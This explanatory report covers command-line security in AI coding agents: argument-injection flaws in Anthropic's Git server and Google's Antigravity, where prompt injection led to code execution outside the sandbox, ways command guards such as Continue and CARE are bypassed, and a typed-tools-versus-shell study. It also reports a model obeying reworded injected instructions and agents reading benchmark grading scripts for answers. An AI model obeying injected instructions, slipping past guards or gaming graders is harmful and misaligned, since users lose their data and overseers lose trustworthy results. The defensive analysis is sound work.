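The first check looks at how the value is spelled, and it blocks the specific mistake that Cyata reported. The second looks at what the value means and accepts it only if it names a version, which is what the parameter is for. The developer therefore doesn't have to know which of Git's options are dangerous or which options a later release will add.

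This makes the second check stronger. It is an allowlist for a single value, and its entries come from the project itself, so nobody has to maintain them. The check also catches harmless mistakes, such as a misspelled branch name, before Git runs.

PHPMailer also checked what its input meant, but the check failed because a valid email address could still contain text that a shell would split. The Git server's check is more likely to work. The check and the command that follows it both look up the same name in the same project, so they are less likely to interpret the text differently.

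Someone who can tamper with the project's files might still get past the lookup by creating a version whose name begins with a dash. A comment in the repaired code gives this as the reason for also using a weaker check, which refuses any name with a leading dash. This check causes almost no inconvenience, since people have little reason to give a version such a name.

In September 2026, OSV's *git-mcp-server 2.15.1 Argument Injection via Git Ref Parameters* recorded the same mistake in a separate server with a similar name. Three of that server's tools accepted version names without checking for a leading dash, so a caller could write files outside the project. VulnCheck's entry of the same title rates the flaw 8.7 (high) and lists versions up to 2.15.3 as affected.

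### Two flaws in the choice of folder

Cyata found two more flaws in Anthropic's server, and neither involved an option. Both concerned the parameter that names the project's folder.

A user could start the Git server with a setting that limited it to one project. But the tools also accepted a folder with each call, and the server never compared that folder with the setting. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package* explains that this flaw, CVE-2025-68145, let a caller work on any other Git project the server could reach. The fix works out the real locations of the allowed folder and the requested folder, then compares them.

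The other flaw, CVE-2025-68143, was in `git_init`, a tool that turned a folder into a new Git project. It accepted any folder on the computer, and the server's other tools could then work on the new project. Cyata reported that an attacker could combine this flaw with a separate tool for writing files to run code. Anthropic removed `git_init` in version 2025.9.25 because the server was meant only for existing projects. When few people need a tool, removing it is the most reliable fix, because no parameters are left to check.

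Anthropic first closed Cyata's report of these two flaws as "informative", meaning that it didn't call for a fix, but reopened it after Cyata showed what they could lead to. The first decision is easier to understand if you consider the Git server alone. But an agent often has several MCP servers as well as its built-in tools, and a permission that looks harmless in one can become dangerous when another provides a capability the first lacks. Cyata therefore advises users to review which servers run together, which the developer of any single server can't do for them.

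A path can also mislead the person who approves it. In July 2026, Wiz's *GhostApproval* reported that file-writing tools in six coding assistants could change a different file from the one shown for approval. AWS, Cursor and Google fixed the problem, but Anthropic disputed that it was a vulnerability.

### Antigravity: a search outside the sandbox

Antigravity is Google's code editor with a built-in agent. One of the agent's tools, `find_by_name`, searches for files and folders by name. *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity* (Lisichkin, 2026) lists seven parameters for it, including the folder to search, the maximum depth and the name pattern. Antigravity ran the search with `fd`, a newer and faster alternative to `find`.

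Some of the seven parameters are narrow, such as the depth, which is a number. The pattern has to be free text because people search for all kinds of names. Antigravity passed the pattern to `fd` without checking it or separating it from the options, so `fd` treated a pattern with a leading dash as an option. Lisichkin, a researcher at Pillar Security, found that a prompt injection could use this, together with the agent's permission to create files, to run an attacker's code without any further action by the user.

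The documentation for `fd` already covered this mistake. Its help text warns that `fd` will treat a pattern with a leading dash as a flag unless `--` comes first (Jaid, 2024, *fd --help*). Its manual states that options may appear anywhere on the command line (docs.rs, *fd-find 10.4.2*), so Antigravity's developers couldn't have solved the problem by putting the pattern after their own options.

The attack worked even in Secure Mode, Antigravity's strictest setting, which limited network access, prevented writes outside the project and ran commands in a sandbox. Antigravity classed `find_by_name` as a built-in tool, not a shell command, and ran it before Secure Mode's restrictions on commands applied. Lisichkin confirmed the flaw with Secure Mode on and automatic execution of commands off.

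Google received the report on 7 January 2026 and had fixed the flaw by 28 February. Pillar Security published the details on 20 April.

Secure Mode restricted programs started through the terminal, but the search tool also started a program, `fd`, which has the user's full rights whichever kind of tool starts it. Treating the search as a built-in tool was reasonable if one looked only at its parameters, because searching for a file name is not the same as running a command.

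A sandbox around every program that Antigravity started would have covered the file search too. The attacker's code might still have run and damaged the project, but it could not have used the network or changed files outside the project.

Lisichkin concludes that developers should move from cleaning up input to isolating execution. That seems right as a general priority, because a developer can overlook one parameter among hundreds. But for this flaw, placing `--` before the pattern would also have worked and been far easier.

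Google may since have extended the boundary to cover more than commands. Google Cloud's *Configure AI developer tools settings*, a guide for administrators, describes a sandbox mode for Antigravity that restricts "agent tools", a broader term than commands. According to a table in the guide, the mode is off by default, and Antigravity by default runs terminal commands in the user's ordinary environment without asking.

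Other products have limits similar to those of the old Secure Mode. Zed tells its users that its sandbox covers the agent's terminal and web-fetching tools, but not its file-editing tool or any MCP servers. A Git server like Anthropic's would therefore run outside the sandbox, and a flaw in one of the server's parameters would expose everything the user's account can reach.

### What the option terminator can and can't do

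Antigravity's command lacked the option terminator, `--`, which marks everything after it as data. The Open Group includes it in the syntax guidelines of POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems.

This suits a search pattern well because it allows any pattern. Someone can still search for a file named `-old.py`, which a rule against leading dashes would prevent. The developer also doesn't need to know which options the program has.

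Not every program recognizes the terminator. Bash Hackers Wiki's *End of Options* notes that POSIX makes exceptions for `echo`, for historical reasons, and for `test`, a program that compares values, because of how it reads its arguments. A developer therefore has to check each program's manual for the versions that users have installed.

Many Git commands give `--` a different meaning. In `git diff`, it separates the names of versions from the names of files. If the Git server's developers had followed the usual advice and put `--` before the target, they would have closed the security hole but broken the tool, because Git would have looked for a file named `main` when the agent asked for the version named `main`. Git's manual explains that `--` can't separate options from versions in such commands, and recommends `--end-of-options` instead.

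Even where the `--` terminator works, it only prevents the program from reading later arguments as options. A path after `--` can still lead outside the project. If a shell reads the line first, it can still act on special characters in the data. A program such as `sed` can still treat an ordinary argument as a script to run.

The Git server and Antigravity therefore needed different main defences. The server can check a target against the known names of a project's versions, but no such list exists for legitimate search patterns. A pattern that matches nothing can still be a reasonable search, and its meaning doesn't show whether it is safe. Antigravity therefore has to rely mainly on keeping the pattern separate from the command's options.

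### Trail of Bits' ranking

In October 2025, three months before Google received Lisichkin's report, the security firm Trail of Bits published a general warning about argument injection in agents, *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*. ("RCE" is remote code execution, in which an attacker runs code on someone else's computer.) In three popular agents that the firm didn't name, harmful arguments to pre-approved commands or to a search tool could run an attacker's code without the user's approval.

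Trail of Bits sees good reasons for developers to use existing programs such as `find`, `grep` and `git`. They are much faster than a typical replacement, and years of use have exposed many of their bugs. Using them also means less code to write and maintain. The firm ranks three ways to keep these advantages without giving the agent access to everything else the programs can do.

The first defense is a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach regardless of its arguments, so the developer doesn't have to predict every harmful combination. The limits are hard to set because they have to block harmful actions without preventing legitimate work. Trail of Bits notes that the cloud versions of these agents already run in sandboxes and argues that the versions on people's own computers should have the same protection.

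A separate handler for each tool comes second. The handler receives the agent's values, validates them and builds the command, as the tools in Anthropic's Git server do. Trail of Bits considers handlers much better than a list of safe commands, because developers can check input in one place and reuse the code that checks it. The firm recommends that every handler put `--` before the caller's text and start the program without a shell. However, a handler protects only against the mistakes its author thought of.

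The firm puts a list of safe commands last and calls it "fundamentally flawed" without a sandbox. Blocking all arguments would make the listed programs useless, and blocking only the dangerous ones is impractical because together these programs have hundreds of options. Developers who still keep such a list should shorten it drastically and regularly compare it with public catalogues of ordinary programs that attackers can misuse.

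The firm based the ranking on its experience auditing agents and offers no measurements to support it. Still, its low opinion of command lists fits the histories of Claude Code and OpenClaw, whose lists needed repeated fixes.

Antigravity had a sandbox, supposedly the strongest defence, but the file search ran outside it, which left the tool's handler as the only protection. Trail of Bits presents handlers mainly as a fallback for developers who can't use a sandbox, but a product with a sandbox still needs sound handlers for every tool the sandbox doesn't cover.

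### One search tool, built three ways

Suppose a developer gives an agent a typed tool for requests like "find the Python files in this project". The tool takes two text parameters, `pattern` and `folder`. The agent sees the same tool however the developer implements it.

The quickest way is to pass both values on to `fd`:

`["fd", "--glob", pattern, folder]`

The developer adds `--glob` so that `fd` accepts simple patterns such as `*.py`. The tool runs `fd` without a shell, and every test with an ordinary pattern will succeed. Antigravity used roughly this design, and it failed there.

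A more careful developer validates the folder and separates the options from the data. The tool works out where the folder really is, following any links, and refuses it if it lies outside the project. Then it runs this:

`["/usr/bin/fd", "--glob", "--", pattern, folder]`

The full path prevents a different program named `fd` from running, which could happen in OpenClaw. The pattern is still free text, but `fd` can now parse it only as a pattern.

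The third way uses two functions from Python's standard library instead of an external program. After the same check on the folder, `os.walk` goes through the folder and everything below it, and `fnmatch` compares each file's name with the pattern.

| What the caller can do | Text passed on | Validated and separated | Library only |
|---|---|---|---|
| List matching files in the project | Yes | Yes | Yes |
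| Search for a name that begins with a dash | No, `fd` reads it as an option | Yes | Yes |
| List files elsewhere on the computer | Yes, wherever the user can | No | No |
| List hidden files and files that Git ignores | Yes, by adding options | Usually not, since `fd` skips them by default | Yes, unless the developer excludes them |
| Use the search program's other options | Yes | No | There is no search program |
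| Start other programs | Yes, with all the user's rights | No, unless `fd` has a flaw of its own | No |

None of the three versions prevents prompt injection, so an attacker may still choose the pattern. The first version may give the attacker access to the whole account, while the second and third reveal only a list of file names.

The difference between the second and third versions is smaller. The second still starts a program with more authority than a search needs, so a sandbox around `fd` would add some protection. The third is the narrowest of the three because it contains no code for starting a program. It will probably be slower on a large project, and the developer has to reimplement any useful `fd` behaviour, such as skipping hidden files, which sometimes contain passwords.

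The lost behaviour can include a security check, as happened in Anthropic's Git server. Its `git_add` tool, which adds files to a project's next saved version, called a library function instead of running Git. Git refuses files from outside the project, but according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2630*, the library function didn't check this for some paths. A caller could add a private file from elsewhere on the computer, and a later upload of the project might expose it. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.14 by having the tool run Git instead.

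## Checking the whole command line: the Continue and CARE guards

Typed tools suit tasks that a developer can foresee. A coding agent also has to build, test and install software in ways that nobody listed in advance, so most products keep a general shell tool and check commands before running them. In Claude Code and OpenClaw, that check often failed because it parsed a command differently from Bash. The guard in Continue, an open-source coding agent, and CARE, a research system from July 2026, both try to avoid this by parsing the command as Bash would.

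### Continue's five steps

Before Continue runs a shell command, a component called the evaluator classifies the command as allowed without the user's approval, allowed only with approval, or blocked whatever the user's settings. *GuardFall*, a June 2026 survey by the security firm Adversa AI, breaks the evaluator's work into five steps.

Continue's evaluator first splits the line into words by Bash's rules and removes the quotation marks, which leaves roughly the words that Bash will act on. A guard that searches the typed text instead can miss a dangerous program's name if quotation marks disguise the spelling, because Bash removes them later.

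Next, Continue looks for variables. If it finds one, it asks the user about the whole command, even if the program's name looks harmless. It doesn't try to work out the variable's value, which may not be clear from the text alone.

The third step deals with nested commands, whose output Bash inserts into the line. Continue extracts the inner command and evaluates it the same way. The verdict on the whole line can't be more permissive than the verdict on the inner command.

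Then Continue checks where a pipe ends. A pipe, written `|`, sends one program's output to another program. Usually the second program only processes text, but if it is a shell or an interpreter such as Python, it may run that text as code. Continue asks the user whenever a pipe ends in such a program, without examining the text.

Finally, Continue compares the command with a short list of forbidden actions, such as formatting a disk or deleting system folders. It blocks these even if the user has permitted them.

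Suppose the agent wants to count a project's Python files:

`find . -name "*.py" | wc -l`

The line has no variables or nested commands, the pipe ends in a program that only counts, and the forbidden list doesn't cover the line, so none of Continue's five steps triggers an interruption.

Only the last step requires someone to have listed the danger in advance. The second and fourth steps only check whether the command's text is too ambiguous to tell if it is safe. This is much easier than what OpenClaw's developers were attempting, because a guard that can tell Bash will expand a variable doesn't have to reproduce Bash's rules for expanding it. Adversa AI estimates that an experienced engineer could rebuild the evaluator in two days.

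The firm put 21 test commands through the evaluator, which allowed none of them to run without permission. It also ran 24 live trials with a real model. In default mode, Continue blocked the command or asked for approval every time. The firm then turned on automatic mode in Continue's command-line version, which skips the approval prompts. In that mode, 18 of the 24 commands ran or would have run, and the forbidden list stopped the other six.

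So Continue's perfect result in default mode depended on the user's answer in three quarters of the trials. The testers in Anthropic's study rarely rejected dangerous commands, so this protection is weaker than the perfect result suggests.

Continue describes automatic mode as allowing all tools without prompting, and its *Tool Permissions* page says the mode also overrides permission rules that users have written themselves. A later advisory, VulnCheck's *Continue CLI through 1.5.47 Incomplete Destructive Command Denylist*, reports that the list of forbidden commands is incomplete and rates the flaw as high severity, at 8.3. The list is the only barrier to destructive commands when the command-line version runs unattended, because nobody is there to respond to checks that can only ask for approval. The advisory also covers headless mode, which Continue recommends for scripts and automated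 pipelines.

### Ten exposed agents

The survey began with a flaw in Hermes, an open-source agent that compared commands with about 30 forbidden patterns. Adversa AI then chose ten other popular open-source agents, including Continue. For each one, the researchers looked for any code that checks commands and ran test commands through it. They then carried out full attacks on the running agents, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model and a marker file to reveal any damage. They judged ten of the eleven agents exposed and sorted those ten into four kinds of design.

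Hermes, opencode and Goose search the raw text of a command for forbidden patterns. Goose missed 22 of 23 test commands and opencode missed all 16. Although opencode parses each command into its grammatical parts, it compares its patterns with the raw text of those parts, so the parsing helps very little.

Cline and Roo Code split a command into words before matching. Roo Code missed 4 of 18 test commands. Cline's check is optional. It missed 8 of 13 commands with only a denylist, and 2 of the same 13 when an allowlist was added. The remaining failures mostly involved permitted programs, such as `find`, that certain options make destructive.

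Aider, Plandex and Open Interpreter don't analyse commands by default and leave the user to decide whether to run them. Each has a setting that removes the approval prompt for at least some commands. A settings file in a downloaded project could turn on automatic execution in Aider.

OpenHands and SWE-agent run commands in a container, which is a disposable, isolated environment. Both also have a documented local mode that runs commands on the user's computer, and the researchers used that mode in their attacks on these two agents.

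The "ten of eleven" figure therefore combines different kinds of failure. The pattern checks in the first group failed while working as designed, whereas the containers worked until someone switched them off. If a documented off switch is enough to count an agent as exposed, Continue is exposed too, because 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded or would have succeeded in its automatic mode. It is more useful to compare guards that were switched on, which ranged from opencode's, with 16 misses out of 16, to Continue's, with none out of 21.

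Even that comparison is limited, because the AI security firm wrote the test commands itself, and the number varied between agents since not every test applied to every guard. According to the survey, Continue's evaluator still misses some nested commands and many harmful options, so its score of zero doesn't mean that it catches every attack of these kinds. SecurityWeek's *Decades-Old Bash Tricks Expose AI Coding Agents to Supply Chain Attacks* reports less carefully that one agent "blocked all of the tricks".

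All the live trials used one model on one operating system, macOS. The researchers didn't test closed products such as Claude Code and Cursor. SecurityWeek emphasizes that an attack could succeed only if the model followed the hidden instructions and the user had either turned on automatic execution or turned off the sandbox.

### The model, the user or the container

Continue's guard is cautious enough to require approval for many ordinary commands, including ones that refer to the home folder through a variable or create a folder named after today's date. A developer may have to approve several harmless commands in each session. Adversa AI concedes that this friction drives people to automatic mode, and it offers no solution.

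The firm still argues that the agent has to check commands itself, because the alternatives, such as relying on the model, are worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reliably refused a direct request to run a destructive command, but it issued the same command when the request looked like a routine step in a project's files. In the trial with Cline, the model spotted an injected instruction and ran a harmless search instead, but it complied when the researchers reworded the instruction to sound more authoritative.

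Relying on the user has the familiar problem of approval fatigue. The user also sees only the resulting command, while the agent may have just read dozens of files from a stranger's project. An automated pipeline usually has no user to ask.

The case against containers is less convincing. According to the survey, a container "doesn't check, it just moves the blast radius". The command still runs, and it can reach the real project and real passwords if the developer has put them inside the container. But a container limits the harm however the command is written, which no parser can do. One of the firm's own trials supports this: SWE-agent ran a command to delete everything on the system, and the marker file outside the container was unchanged. According to the survey itself, a container is sound protection when the user could lose everything inside it without serious harm.

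The remaining objection is that people turn containers off, especially in automated pipelines and on their own laptops, where containers are inconvenient. They do, but they turn on Continue's automatic mode for much the same reasons.

Another of the survey's examples supports using a container. An agent in an automated pipeline runs a project's ordinary test command, but the file that defines what the tests do contains a harmful instruction. A guard could parse the command perfectly and find nothing wrong with it. Running the command in a container that held no passwords would at least keep passwords out of reach.

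### CARE: a score for each command

Continue prompts the user about doubtful commands. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that tries to settle most of them with a score and consults a language model about some of the rest. The name stands for Canonicalization, Attribution, and Resolution Engine, after the guard's three stages.

CARE canonicalizes a command, which means rewriting it in a standard form. It removes outer wrappers, resolves quotation marks and simple variables, and decodes some disguised text, without running anything. It also keeps the original wording so that later rules can examine both versions.

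In the attribution stage, CARE collects four kinds of evidence and gives each a score from 0 to 1. The first kind concerns the program. A table sorts about 250 program names into risk classes, and particular options can raise the score. For example, `find` starts at zero but scores higher if its options start a shell.

The second score depends on the files involved. Reading an ordinary system file scores 0.10 and writing to one scores 0.70, while any use of login keys or saved cloud passwords scores at least 0.85. A list of read-only programs makes no such distinction. The third score comes from 139 patterns for known attack techniques, most of them from public catalogues. The fourth depends on the structure of the line, such as whether a pipe ends in a shell.

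CARE then takes a weighted sum:

score = 0.3 × program + 0.3 × files + 0.3 × patterns + 0.1 × structure

A command that scores below 0.15 runs, one that scores 0.35 or more is blocked, and anything in between gets a warning. Liu and colleagues describe the score as a rule of thumb, not a probability.

One of their examples is an `rsync` command that copies a finished build to another server. It scores 0.40 for the program, because `rsync` uses the network, and 0.75 for the pattern, because it sends files to another machine. The other two scores are zero, so the weighted total is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.345, just below the threshold for an automatic block.

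In the resolution stage, CARE immediately blocks a command if the warning rests on strong evidence, such as access to a saved password. It sends other warnings, along with the evidence, to a language model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. The model is instructed to answer with one word, "safe" or "dangerous", and to choose "dangerous" when uncertain. The model judged the `rsync` command safe. CARE can also run without the model and block every command that gets a warning.

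### False alarms and missed commands

The main test used 220 dangerous commands, mostly from public collections of attack techniques, and 329 safe ones, mostly from a public collection of ordinary shell commands. Liu and colleagues tuned the weights and thresholds on a separate set. They kept variants of the same command in the same set, so that near-copies of the tuning data wouldn't inflate the test results.

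They also tested other guards on the same commands, including a list of 22 forbidden patterns, their own version of a published defence for OpenClaw, a language model that judged every command, and Granite Guardian, IBM's general model for detecting unsafe text.

| Guard | Dangerous commands detected | Safe commands blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 22 forbidden patterns | 17.27% | 0% |
| Defence for OpenClaw | 57.27% | 0.30% |
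| Language model judging every command | 67.27% | 11.25% |
| Granite Guardian | 82.27% | 45.90% |
| CARE with its model | 75.91% | 0.91% |
| CARE without its model | 75.91% | 1.82% |
| CARE without its model, warning from 0.10 | 96.82% | 23.10% |

Both standard versions of CARE caught 167 of the 220 dangerous commands. The model checked only 23 of the 549 commands and reversed three verdicts, all on harmless `rsync` transfers. This reduced false alarms from six to three, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

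The last row of the table shows that starting the warnings at 0.10 instead of 0.15 catches nearly all the dangerous commands but blocks almost a quarter of the safe ones. Raising the threshold to 0.25 reduces detection to 48% and prevents no false alarms. The default suits this set of commands well, but another mix could need a different threshold.

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms, because most commands are harmless. Liu and colleagues work through a case in which 100 of 10,000 commands are dangerous. CARE with its model would block 76 of the dangerous commands and about 90 harmless ones, so more than half of its blocks would be mistakes. Without the model, it would block about 180 harmless commands.

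Those estimates may be optimistic. On three other test sets, which included safe commands that looked dangerous, CARE with its model raised false alarms on 8% to 13% of the safe commands. At 8%, it would mistakenly block about 800 of the same 10,000 commands.

False alarms may be a bigger problem for an agent than for a person, because the agent tries again and may be blocked repeatedly. The researchers tested this on 300 harmless tasks, with up to five turns for each. Agents completed 65% of the tasks with no guard and the same share with CARE, which blocked four commands. They completed 49% with Granite Guardian, which blocked commands 529 times.

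CARE stopped fewer AI-written attacks when it used its judge model. Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote 600 commands in response to requests for harmful actions, and the researchers ran them in a container. With no guard, 74.83% of the commands succeeded. CARE reduced this to 37.33% without the model but only to 52.50% with it, because the model approved commands that CARE would otherwise have blocked. Liu and colleagues suggest this happened because the same model had written the attacks, but they didn't test a judge from another family. Until someone does, the version without a model is the safer choice for anyone worried mainly about prompt injection.

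CARE also examines each command separately, without access to the user's request. It can't determine whether the user wanted a folder deleted, and it can miss an attack that downloads a file, makes it executable and runs it in three separate commands. Liu and colleagues conclude that sandboxing is still necessary. The tests also used commands fixed in advance, while a real attacker can keep trying different commands until CARE misses one.

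### The same mismatch in October 2026

*Coding-Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) covers two mid-October advisories about agents whose checks didn't match what Bash ran. Mistral Vibe could approve a harmless-looking command without detecting a second command hidden inside it. Version 2.25.4 had fixed this flaw in September. Roo Code removed part of a command before checking it, so it could approve a command that Bash interpreted differently. This flaw won't be fixed because the project shut down in May.

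Roo Code already had a record of such flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63108* (2026) describes one from July that involved nested commands. VulnCheck's *Roo-Code 3.54.0 Auto-Approve Bypass via Shell Parser Word-Boundary Mismatch* describes another, officially labeled "Interpretation Conflict", meaning that two programs read the same input differently. Both Roo Code and Mistral Vibe did more than search raw text for forbidden words. Mistral Vibe used a dedicated Bash parser, and Roo Code had caught 14 of the 18 commands in Adversa AI's survey.

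## Typed tools against a shell: a controlled comparison

Instead of repairing command checks, a developer can give the agent only typed tools and no shell, which leaves no command line to check. Whether this is practical depends on how much work the agent can still do, which a September 2026 study measured.

### The case for each

With typed tools, the developer decides in advance what the agent can do. An agent that can only search, read and edit files can't install software, even if a prompt injection tells it to. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) compares command-line access with typed tools offered through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and lists related advantages of typed tools. An administrator can permit each tool separately for each user. A structured log records who called which tool, while a shell's history is unreliable. The tool's code can check each named value before using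 it. The agent can't reach the hidden options of the programs underneath, unless the tool passes text to them unchecked, as Anthropic's Git server did.

The main argument for a shell is that models already know how to use one. Their training data contains decades of manual pages, tutorials and scripts, so they can use `find` or `git` without being told how. They have to learn about a typed tool from a description sent with the request. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) points out that most agent products resend all the descriptions with every request, because a model retains nothing between requests. GitHub's official MCP server alone has 44 tools. A shell needs only one description, however many programs the agent runs.

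A shell also lets the agent combine steps. To find the ten largest Python files in a project with typed tools, the agent might list the files, request their sizes and then compare them, and every intermediate result takes up space in the model's context. In a shell, one line can do all of this and return only the ten names.

### Five interfaces for the same work

In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, tested how much these differences matter for office work. They gave agents the same tasks and basic instructions but changed the tools. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

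One group of agents had only typed tools, another had only a shell, and a third had both. A fourth had a shell and a folder that persisted between tasks, and was encouraged to save useful scripts there as new tools. The fifth used programmatic tool calling, in which the model writes a short program that can act only by calling the typed tools.

The tasks came from two benchmarks. One, TheAgentCompany, has 174 tasks in a simulated software firm, where agents use a chat service, a file store, a code-hosting service and a project tracker, and can message 17 simulated coworkers. In one task, the agent compares résumés in the file store with hiring requirements posted in the chat. The benchmark has no typed tools for language models, so the researchers wrote 60. Its own programs score agents by the checkpoints they complete.

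APEX-Agents has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, such as reviewing a contract or valuing a company in a spreadsheet. Here the researchers used the benchmark's own 20 typed tools and its shell, which restricts file access. A language model graded the results against a list of criteria.

The table gives the average score and the estimated cost per task.

| Interface | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
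|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | 44.9%, $1.20 | 45.3%, $0.66 | 41.1%, $0.73 | 39.8%, $0.52 |
| Shell and typed tools | 67.2%, $0.55 | 66.3%, $0.60 | 47.2%, $0.60 | 45.5%, $0.42 |
| Shell | 69.4%, $0.37 | 67.1%, $0.56 | 48.5%, $0.48 | 44.6%, $0.40 |
| Shell with saved tools | 67.1%, $0.35 | 66.4%, $0.61 | 46.9%, $0.50 | 45.9%, $0.44 |
| Programmatic tool calling | 52.9%, $0.64 | 45.1%, $0.54 | 40.1%, $0.61 | 37.8%, $0.48 |

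The shell alone beat typed tools in all four comparisons. On TheAgentCompany, it also roughly doubled the share of tasks that agents solved completely, from about a quarter to about half. Averaged over the two models, the shell scored 24.6 points higher on TheAgentCompany (95% confidence interval 20.6 to 29.0) and 6.2 points higher on APEX-Agents (3.6 to 8.7), so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Still, of the 960 paired results on APEX-Agents, 596 were ties, and typed tools did better in 144.

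The shell was also cheaper because models used fewer tokens with it. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads or writes, and providers charge for each one. On TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 used an average of 945,000 tokens per task with typed tools and 264,000 with a shell, a reduction of 72%. The smallest reduction was 19%, for GPT-5.5 on the same benchmark.

Adding typed tools to the shell raised the cost in every case and made no detectable difference to the score. It also doesn't improve security, because the shell is still available. Alier Forment and colleagues found that agents don't reliably choose the typed tools. In 21 runs, they attached GitHub's typed tools but left other routes open. Six runs used only the typed tools, and six used only the shell. Telling the agents to use the typed tools changed little, but removing the credentials for the other route was much more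 effective.

Saved tools didn't detectably improve scores either. The agents wrote 75 and reused 42 in later tasks, but a model that can write a suitable command in seconds may gain little from a saved tool.

### Programmatic tool calling

Programmatic tool calling is meant to let agents combine steps as they would in a shell while still limiting them to a fixed set of actions. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* gives the example of finding which of 20 employees have exceeded their budgets. With ordinary typed tools, the model requests each employee's expenses separately and reads thousands of entries, whereas with programmatic calling it writes one program that looks up all 20 and prints the names of those over budget.

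In Anthropic's version, the Python program runs in an isolated container. When it reaches a tool call, it pauses, and the developer's application receives the tool's name and arguments, as it would for an ordinary call. The application can still check the call and refuse it. If it allows the call, it runs the tool and returns the result, and the program continues. As *ProgAgent* (2026) explains, the intermediate results stay in the program's variables, so the model reads only what the program prints.

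In the study by Mak and colleagues, this used fewer tokens than ordinary typed calls. Token use fell by 57% for Opus 4.8 and 48% for GPT-5.5 on TheAgentCompany, and by 15% and 22%, respectively, on APEX-Agents. Opus 4.8's score on TheAgentCompany improved, but the other three scores fell slightly.

Programmatic calling lets models combine the same typed tools in a program, so it should have recovered much of the shell's lead if that lead came mainly from combining steps. It recovered only 3.5 points of the 24.6-point lead on TheAgentCompany and none on APEX-Agents, which suggests that the lead came mainly from something else. However, the models may not have used programmatic calling well. On TheAgentCompany, only 65% of their programs ran successfully, compared with 93% of ordinary typed calls, and a typical program contained only about two tool calls.

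Newer models may be better at calling tools programmatically. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared programmatic calls with ordinary ones on 309 requests, using 14 models. Programmatic calling did at least as well with 11 of them, including the newest from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The other three, all OpenAI models, failed mostly because they wrote line breaks incorrectly, which crashed their programs. The test was narrower than an office task because the tools did no real work. It measured only whether a model called the right tools with the right values.

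The savings depend on the task. Anthropic reports that programmatic calling cut billed input tokens by about 38% on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, without affecting accuracy. It raised costs by about 8% on customer-service tasks that needed only one or two calls at a time.

A program that calls typed tools isn't automatically limited to them. Mak and colleagues enforced the limit by running the programs in a restricted version of Python that offered no shell and no way to act except through the tools. Patel and colleagues, who were studying accuracy, not security, ran theirs in an ordinary shell process. OpenAI includes shells among the tools it supports for programmatic calling, so a developer who wants a fixed set of narrow actions has to leave shells out. Anthropic warns that a tool's result may contain code from outside, which is dangerous if the program runs it.

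### How well the result holds up

The comparison's biggest weakness is that the researchers wrote one of the two tool sets themselves. The shell's lead over their 60 tools was four times its lead over the 20 that came with APEX-Agents. The benchmarks involve different kinds of work, so this alone doesn't prove the 60 tools were poor, but other details suggest they limited the agents.

According to Mak and colleagues, the typed tools covered the functions relevant to the tasks, but not everything an agent could reach through a shell. None of the 60 tools can run a program or tests, and the shell's lead was largest in software engineering, where programmers do both constantly. When agents with typed tools failed on TheAgentCompany, it was mostly because they delivered incomplete work or had access problems.

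The scripts that agents saved also suggest which typed tools were missing. On APEX-Agents, agents used the most popular script, which extracted text from documents, in 254 of the 960 task attempts, and no typed tool corresponded directly to it. Developers could turn common scripts into typed tools. This would probably narrow the gap with the shell, but it may not close it, because each new tool needs a description and its own checks. Adding a tool that runs any program would amount to restoring the shell.

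The study measured performance and cost but not resistance to attack, and the researchers didn't plant instructions in the documents to see which agents would obey them. During development, however, some agents with a shell read the answers in the benchmark's public grading scripts, or opened the simulated coworkers' files instead of talking to them. The researchers blocked the grading scripts and encrypted the coworkers' information before the runs they report. No attacker was involved, but this shows how a shell can give an agent access that the task's designers didn't foresee.

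*ToolHazard* (2026) found that prompt injections succeeded substantially more often when tools returned free-form text than when they returned structured formats such as JSON, possibly because structure makes it clearer where the data begins and ends. This is indirect evidence that typed tools may be more resistant to injection, since they often return JSON while most command-line programs print free text. But a shell command can also produce JSON, and a typed tool may return a whole web page.

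Cost comparisons also vary with the agent product. Alier Forment and colleagues compared typed MCP tools with a command line for one software task in several products. Typed tools used between 0.43 and 29 times as many tokens as the command line, a result the researchers call inconclusive. The choice of product mattered more, and the most expensive product cost twenty times as much as the cheapest. Mak and colleagues used the same underlying agent software throughout, which removed this variation but means their savings may not carry over to other software.

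Mak and colleagues advise using only a shell where a company can isolate whatever the agent runs, and programmatic tool calling where security or compliance rules require a fixed set of tools. The advice is reasonable, but both parts need qualification. Isolating the computer doesn't restrict what an agent does with its accounts on other services, so a company would also have to limit the permissions of those accounts. Most of the work in TheAgentCompany goes through such accounts. Where a fixed set of tools is required, programmatic calling mainly saves money, and ordinary typed calls may be just as good for short tasks.

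### What the commands imply for approval rules

Mak and colleagues found that agents in the shell-only condition combined commands or used other shell constructs, such as loops, substitutions or redirections, in 94.3% of their calls on TheAgentCompany and 96.5% on APEX-Agents.

The study doesn't discuss approval rules, so this is an inference from these figures. Suppose an agent product has rules for single plain commands and asks the user about everything else. On TheAgentCompany, a typical task took about 13 calls. If 5.7% of them were plain, the rules would cover fewer than one call per task, and the user would have to judge the other twelve or so.

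Claude Code and Zed split a command line into its parts and check each one, so their rules would cover more lines. But a typical call on TheAgentCompany contained four commands, and the line can run without a prompt only if the rules allow all four. If the rules allowed each command 90% of the time, independently of the others, they would allow all four only 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

Splitting would help less on APEX-Agents, where agents often put a longer program, usually in Python, inside the command. The rule would have to either permit Python, and therefore anything the program does, or require the user to read the program.

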